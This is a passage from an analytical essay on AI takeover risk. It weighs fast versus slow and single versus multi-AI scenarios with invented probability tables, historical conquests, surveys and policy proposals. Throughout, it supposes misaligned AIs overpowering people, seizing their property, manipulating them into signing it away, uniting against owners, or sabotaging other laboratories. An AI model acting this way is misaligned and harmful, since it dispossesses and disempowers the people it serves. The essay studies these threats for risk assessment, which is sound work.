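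India and Mexico are more encouraging examples. Assadi notes that the royal family of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. *On owning galaxies* cites the conquest of Mexico to argue that property rights will disappear, since the Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker and the Spanish took their gold. Both accounts are accurate. The Spanish took what they could carry off, but they left some local rulers in place because this made Mexico easier to run, and Tlaxcala had also fought on their side.

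Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who supposedly planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. In all these examples the conquered kept something because they were useful as farmers, taxpayers, officials or allies. People who live off their property in an economy run by AIs would be of little use in these ways. The survival of some titles also did little for most Mexicans, since epidemics and harsh treatment killed a large majority of them within about a century.

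We can learn little about speed from these cases. The Spanish took the Aztec capital within about two years of landing, while the Cherokee lost their homeland after decades of treaties. Yet the Cherokee kept less of their land than Tlaxcala did. Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to take human property if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts people. This is plausible, but we can't tell from four cases whether the suddenness, the separation or the gap in power causes most of the harm.

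### Partial losses and empty ownership

People might lose part of their property without disaster. Assadi calls Jefferson's policy, which would have taken about nine tenths of the land, economically rational, though not necessarily just. Suppose people own 10 percent of everything and AIs take nine tenths of that share, leaving them with 1 percent. If the economy has grown a hundredfold, they still own as much as the whole world does today. They could live very well on that, as long as it included farmland, clean water and enough energy.

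But partial losses are also harder to prevent. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that limits in war hold best at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. "Never confiscate anyone's property" is such a line, and AIs could easily notice when another AI crossed it, but no conspicuous line separates a 2 percent tax on idle wealth from a 3 percent one. A 5 percent annual tax would take almost two thirds of owners' wealth in 20 years if that wealth didn't grow, yet no single year's tax would look like a theft that should worry AIs.

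People could also keep legal title to everything they own and still lose the use of it. If bidding by AI companies doubles the price of land and energy every six months, a fixed pension buys only 1/64 as much of either after three years. Landowners would gain from these prices, but a tax based on what a data centre would pay for a plot could force a family to sell its home. Shareholders can lose control too. If people own 40 percent of a company and it issues nine new shares to AIs for every existing one, people are left with 4 percent.

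Owners can lose property through a change in the rules, as happened in British India. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company took over several Indian states because their rulers had died without a natural heir, and it refused to recognise the sons they had adopted. The Company could do this without abolishing inheritance because it decided who counted as an heir. AIs that wrote or interpreted the law would have many similar opportunities. *On owning galaxies* adds that a superhuman AI could probably get people to sign their property away in a legally binding contract.

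Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could stay in control even if they owned all the capital at the start and nothing violent happened. Beren compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned nearly all the capital of its time and also controlled politics. In Britain, industry and wider voting rights took more than a century to end the landowners' dominance, and nobody had to seize their estates. Many landowners had time to invest in railways or marry into banking families. In a fast takeoff, people might have only a few months to move their savings into whatever the AIs would need.

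Speed could also help preserve existing ownership. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* suggested that if AIs reliably follow the rules their developers give them, money might keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace it and because the people in charge would mostly be rich and have other things to worry about. This seems right for obedient AIs, but in that case the AIs' obedience would keep people safe from them, and people would need property rights mainly as protection from each other.

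### When many fast AIs remain dangerous

Property rights for AIs would probably do some good in the fast multi-AI case. They would give 20 AIs a known way to divide resources without fighting, and they would remove one reason for all AIs to unite against their owners. They would do less for people, because in a fast takeoff the AIs would normally become able to overpower people while people still own most things, and they would then gain enormously by seizing that property.

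The danger would be smaller if AIs had accumulated property for some years before the takeoff began, and held much of it in the same banks, companies and funds that people use. Governments would have to pass the necessary laws while AIs were still weak and the laws seemed pointless. Even then, the AIs would have to expect the next leader to keep to the rules.

People would also be in danger if no group of AIs could stop the strongest one, or if the AIs that could stop it saw human owners as a separate class. Both problems would be smaller if people kept some real power, such as control of chip factories, but this would help about as much if AIs had no property rights.

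Assadi's guess that the risk might be twice as high without property rights covers every kind of takeoff, and he thinks a very fast one with a single AI is unlikely. If 20 AIs outgrow humanity within six months, the benefit of property rights is probably much smaller, because they might keep the AIs from robbing each other and still leave people with nothing.

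## Combining the judgements into numbers

A case can be very dangerous and still add little to the total risk, because it is unlikely to happen. To get the total, multiply the probability of each case by its conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if that case comes about, and add up the four results. With invented inputs, the calculation looks like this:

| Case | Probability | Conditional risk | Adds to the total | Share of the total |
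|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast single-AI | 10% | 60% | 6% | 30% |
| Fast multi-AI | 40% | 25% | 10% | 51% |
| Slow single-AI | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Slow multi-AI | 45% | 5% | 2.25% | 11% |
| All four | 100% | | 19.75% | 100% |

The total risk is about 20 percent. One AI in a fast takeoff is the most dangerous case if it happens, but half of the total comes from many AIs in a fast takeoff, because that case is four times as likely. This affects which safeguards people should work on, since one that cut the conditional risk by 10 percentage points would lower the total by 4 points in the fast multi-AI case but by only 1 point in the fast single-AI case.

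### How easily the order changes

The order depends mostly on how often a fast takeoff leaves only one AI that matters, and on how dangerous many fast AIs are.

| Change to the example | Fast single-AI case adds | Fast multi-AI case adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| One AI pulls ahead in 40% of fast takeoffs instead of 20% | 12% | 7.5% | 23% |
| Many fast AIs carry a risk of 10% instead of 25% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
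| Many fast AIs carry a risk of 70% instead of 25% | 6% | 28% | 38% |

The fast single-AI case becomes the largest source of risk once one AI pulls ahead in about 30 percent of fast takeoffs. Nobody can estimate that share precisely enough to tell 20 percent from 30. The fast single-AI case also becomes the largest source if the conditional risk with many fast AIs falls below 15 percent. If that conditional risk rises above 60 percent, many fast AIs are worse than one even when the two cases are equally likely. The risk could be that high if a single misaligned AI among 20 were enough to kill everyone.

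The four conditional risks are likely to be wrong in the same direction, because they all depend on how hard alignment is. If all four were half as high, the total would fall to 10 percent and the order of the cases would stay the same. So two people can disagree a lot about the total and still agree about which case matters most.

### What the published figures measure

On AXRP, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent risk of extinction or human slavery if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These estimates are conditional on the law but not on the takeoff, so each is a total over all four cases. Filan pointed out that Assadi was making two claims, that property rights would lower the risk and that the risk would then be low. Someone could accept the first but think the risk would fall from 80 percent to 40.

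Assadi attributes a big part of this risk to a single very fast AI, which fits quite well with his estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion. If every explosion left one dominant AI, and that AI carried the 60 percent risk in the invented example, the total risk from explosions would be 3 to 6 percent.

The doubling is harder to justify. Since property rights would not restrain a single fast AI, they can only reduce the risk in the other three cases. Suppose the risk is 7.5 percent with property rights, of which 4.5 points come from the fast single-AI case. Without property rights the risk is 15 percent, and that case still adds 4.5 points, so the others add 10.5 points instead of 3. Property rights would therefore have to remove more than two thirds of the risk in those three cases. If they also do little to protect people when 20 AIs take off within months,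 nearly all of that reduction has to come from slow takeoffs. Assadi was guessing aloud and corrected himself as he went, so the figures aren't very reliable.

The newest estimates that separate fast from slow progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. It covers catastrophes that AI directly causes and that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

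| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. In the invented example, the average conditional risk is 32 percent in a fast takeoff and 7.5 percent in a slow one, a ratio of about four. Both figures are much higher than the experts'. Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed that rapid progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one.

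But "rapid" in this survey means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, it is only a capable assistant by then. The two scenarios therefore differ in how soon AI becomes powerful, not in the speed of the takeoff. The forecasts also don't distinguish between one AI and many, so they can't provide numbers for the four cases.

An older survey did distinguish them, at least in part. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. Of these researchers, 75 replied. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, training accidentally teaches several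 AIs to seek influence, and they cause the catastrophe once they are capable enough. The other three were AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse.

The median answers for these five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" got 20 percent. Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. For the fast single AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

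Because the survey assumes a catastrophe, its answers are shares of the total risk, like the last column of the first table. A case can account for a small share and still have a very high conditional risk if it is unlikely to happen. Suppose the fast single-AI case accounts for 12 percent of a total risk of 20 percent, and so adds 2.4 percentage points. Its conditional risk is 24 percent if the case has a 10 percent chance of happening, and 80 percent if it has a 3 percent chance.

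In the same survey, 69 percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the case of a single AI in a fast takeoff since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that this may only mean people now expect another catastrophe to come first. The answers are also more than six years old, and respondents gave them before anyone had used AI to do much AI research. They are better evidence of how much expert opinion varied then than of which case is more likely now.

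*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey from 2023, in which AI researchers each answered one of three differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. These figures cover all takeoff speeds and any number of AIs, and they combine extinction with outcomes in which people survive without power.

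### Errors that spoil the comparison

One common mistake is to estimate the chances of a fast takeoff and of a single AI separately, then multiply them. In the invented example, these chances are 50 percent and 15 percent, so multiplying gives 7.5 percent for both the fast and the slow single-AI cases, when the figures should be 10 and 5 percent. The total risk hardly changes, but the fast single-AI case seems to add a quarter less risk than it should. The mistake is easy to spot because it makes a single AI equally likely in a fast or a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who compared fast and slow takeoffs in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, expect more AIs in a slow one, partly because the first developer has time to license its AI to others.

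People also go wrong by counting companies instead of AIs. An estimate probably contains this error if it would change when two companies merged, but not when all their models turned out to share a goal. Suppose that in a quarter of the fast multi-AI cases, the AIs would act together against people. Those cases should be counted as single-AI cases, whose probability then rises from 10 to 20 percent. If the 25 percent risk for many AIs ignored this possibility, the total risk rises to 23 percent. If it already allowed for it, the remaining multi-AI cases must have a risk below 25 percent, and the total doesn't change, because relabelling cases doesn't add risk.

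Confusing conditional risk with total risk leads to arguments in which both sides are right. In the invented example, one person can call a fast takeoff with one AI a 60 percent risk and another can call it a 6 percent risk without disagreeing, because the first figure assumes the scenario happens and the second includes the chance that it doesn't. The usual sign of this confusion is a missing "if". People make the same mistake when they say "This scenario is unlikely, so we needn't prepare for it", because an unlikely scenario can still add more to the total risk than a likely one.

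The estimates also have to refer to the same harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave only a 5 percent chance, even with rapid progress, that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by the same year. Definitions of "x-risk" differ too. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it to mean only extinction by AI, while many others use it for any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Somebody who expects a peaceful but permanent takeover could give 2 percent by Gowers's definition and 40 percent by the wider one.

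The 2020 survey used an even wider definition, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that most respondents probably hadn't thought of them. The survey's total therefore includes risk from having too little AI as well as too much.

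### How policies move probability between cases

A policy can lower the conditional risk within a case, or it can make a safer case more likely. In the invented example, moving 10 points of probability from one case to another changes the total as follows:

| From | To | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast single-AI | Fast multi-AI | −3.5 points |
| Fast single-AI | Slow single-AI | −3 points |
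| Fast multi-AI | Slow multi-AI | −2 points |
| Fast multi-AI | Slow single-AI | +0.5 points |
| Slow multi-AI | Fast multi-AI | +2 points |
| Fast multi-AI | Fast single-AI | +3.5 points |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against choosing a strategy as if a fast takeoff were certain, because the strategy may affect how likely one is. Their example is AI modelled on the human brain, which might be harder to understand and control, but also less able to improve itself. If such a design raised the conditional risk in the fast single-AI case from 60 to 70 percent, but moved half of that case's probability to the slow multi-AI case, the total risk would fall from about 20 percent to 17.5 percent. Anybody who assumed a fast takeoff would reject the design. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still think safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because a slow one would leave time for many more people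 to work on the problem.

#### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the second essay's five proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily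 adopted a 14-day wait.

The length of the wait could decide whether a takeoff is fast. Suppose a takeoff needs four new models, each of which takes a month to build with the help of the one before. Without waits, it lasts four months. Four waits of 14 days stretch it to about six months, and four waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 16 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because older models could keep working during each wait.

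If a law like this applied to every serious developer, it might move 25 points of probability into the slow multi-AI case, 20 from the fast multi-AI case and 5 from the fast single-AI case. The total would then fall from about 20 percent to 13. If the law applied in only one country, it might mainly change who was ahead.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A shared limit affects the number of AIs as well as the speed, because followers can catch up while the leader waits at the limit. This fits OpenAI's view that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But weak enforcement could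 let one developer secretly pass the limit while its competitors stay within it, leading to the fast single-AI case that the limit was supposed to prevent.

Pacing also affects how to read forecasts. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, but they also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause happened and no such AI appeared in 2027, their forecast would not have been wrong.

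#### A leader that slows alone

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a developer three months ahead of its rivals loses six weeks, it keeps about half of its lead. With ability doubling every month, its advantage falls from 8-fold to about 3-fold. The delay makes one AI less likely to pull away from the rest, but it doesn't slow the rivals. If the delay lasts longer than the lead, a rival takes the lead.

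In the invented example, suppose the leader's restraint turns every fast single-AI case into a fast multi-AI one. The total risk falls by 3.5 percentage points if the new leaders are as careful as the old one. If they are less careful, and the risk in a fast multi-AI takeoff rises from 25 to 32 percent, the benefit disappears. A developer that slows down alone therefore does the most good if it uses the time to fix its own model, or if its example persuades others to slow down too.

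#### Merging projects

If the leading developers merged, they would have less reason to hurry and could share what they knew about safety. They would also have more chips and a longer lead over whoever remained. Suppose a merger moves 10 points out of the fast multi-AI case. If the merged project goes slowly, the total rises by half a point, which is too little to matter with inputs this rough. If it goes as fast as before, the total rises by 3.5 points. A merger is therefore worthwhile only if the merged project slows down or becomes much better at alignment, and neither follows from the merger itself. A merger would also make it easier for a few people to rule, unless several governments shared control.

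#### Open weights

Publishing the weights of a leading model narrows the leader's advantage, which makes the single-AI cases less likely. But rivals can build on the published model, so progress may speed up, and nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. If publication moved 5 percentage points of probability to the fast multi-AI case from the fast single-AI case, and 10 from the slow multi-AI case, the two shifts' effects on the overall risk would nearly cancel.

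Copies with the same goals count as one AI, so publishing the model would raise the count only if other companies retrained it enough to change its goals. Some of those companies would also remove its safeguards, which would be tolerable if the other AIs could contain the damage but disastrous if a single attacker could succeed despite them.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish reckless conduct and deter others from it. On AXRP, Assadi praised a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to use them against companies that almost have an intelligence explosion. Courts would punish near misses because nobody can sue after a real catastrophe. If a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, a court would have to charge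 the company $1 trillion for each near miss to make it face that cost in advance.

Hardly any company could pay that. Once the penalty exceeds everything a company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence. Lawsuits also take years, so in a fast takeoff the prospect of damages would have to deter developers before any court had ruled. Smaller penalties could still make developers more careful and shift some probability from both fast cases to the slow ones. Assadi sees this as a partial answer to the case of a single AI in a fast takeoff, though he also thinks it plausible that there is little anyone could do in some versions of that case.

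#### Safeguards that protect bad AIs too

Better computer security, stockpiles of vaccines and a wide distribution of capable AIs all make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but also harder for an aligned AI to stop its misaligned rivals. If the leading AI can't break into other laboratories' computers, it can't sabotage a dangerous project there, even if it is aligned. People could exempt only the aligned AI from these barriers if they knew which AI was aligned, but then they would hardly need the barriers.

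Safeguards of this kind therefore make an outcome with many AIs more likely. In the invented example this lowers the risk, because a single fast AI carries a risk of 60 percent and many fast AIs carry 25 percent. If the fast single AI were very likely to be aligned, and its risk were only 10 percent, the same shift would raise the risk. Racing has a similar effect. A developer that can't win may still reduce the chance of a decisive advantage by staying close behind the leader, since the leader then has less time to use its lead. Anyone who expects a single AI to be misaligned thus has an argument for racing, but the race would also make a fast takeoff more likely. If it turned every fast single-AI case in the example into a fast multi-AI one, the total risk would fall by 3.5 percentage points. The race would cancel that gain if it also moved 17.5 percentage points of probability from the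 slow multi-AI case to the fast one.
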